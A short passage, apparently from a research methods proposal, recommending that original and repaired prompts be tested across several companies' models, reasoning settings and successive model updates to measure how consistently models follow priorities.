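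The trial should include models from several companies and test at least one of them at more than one reasoning setting, since reasoning changed how well models followed priorities. When a company updates one of the models, the researchers should run the same prompts again, because a single comparison of the original and repaired prompts wouldn't show how an update affects each one. A repaired prompt that scores no better than the original on today's model could still be worth having if the model's behaviour changes less with it after the update.
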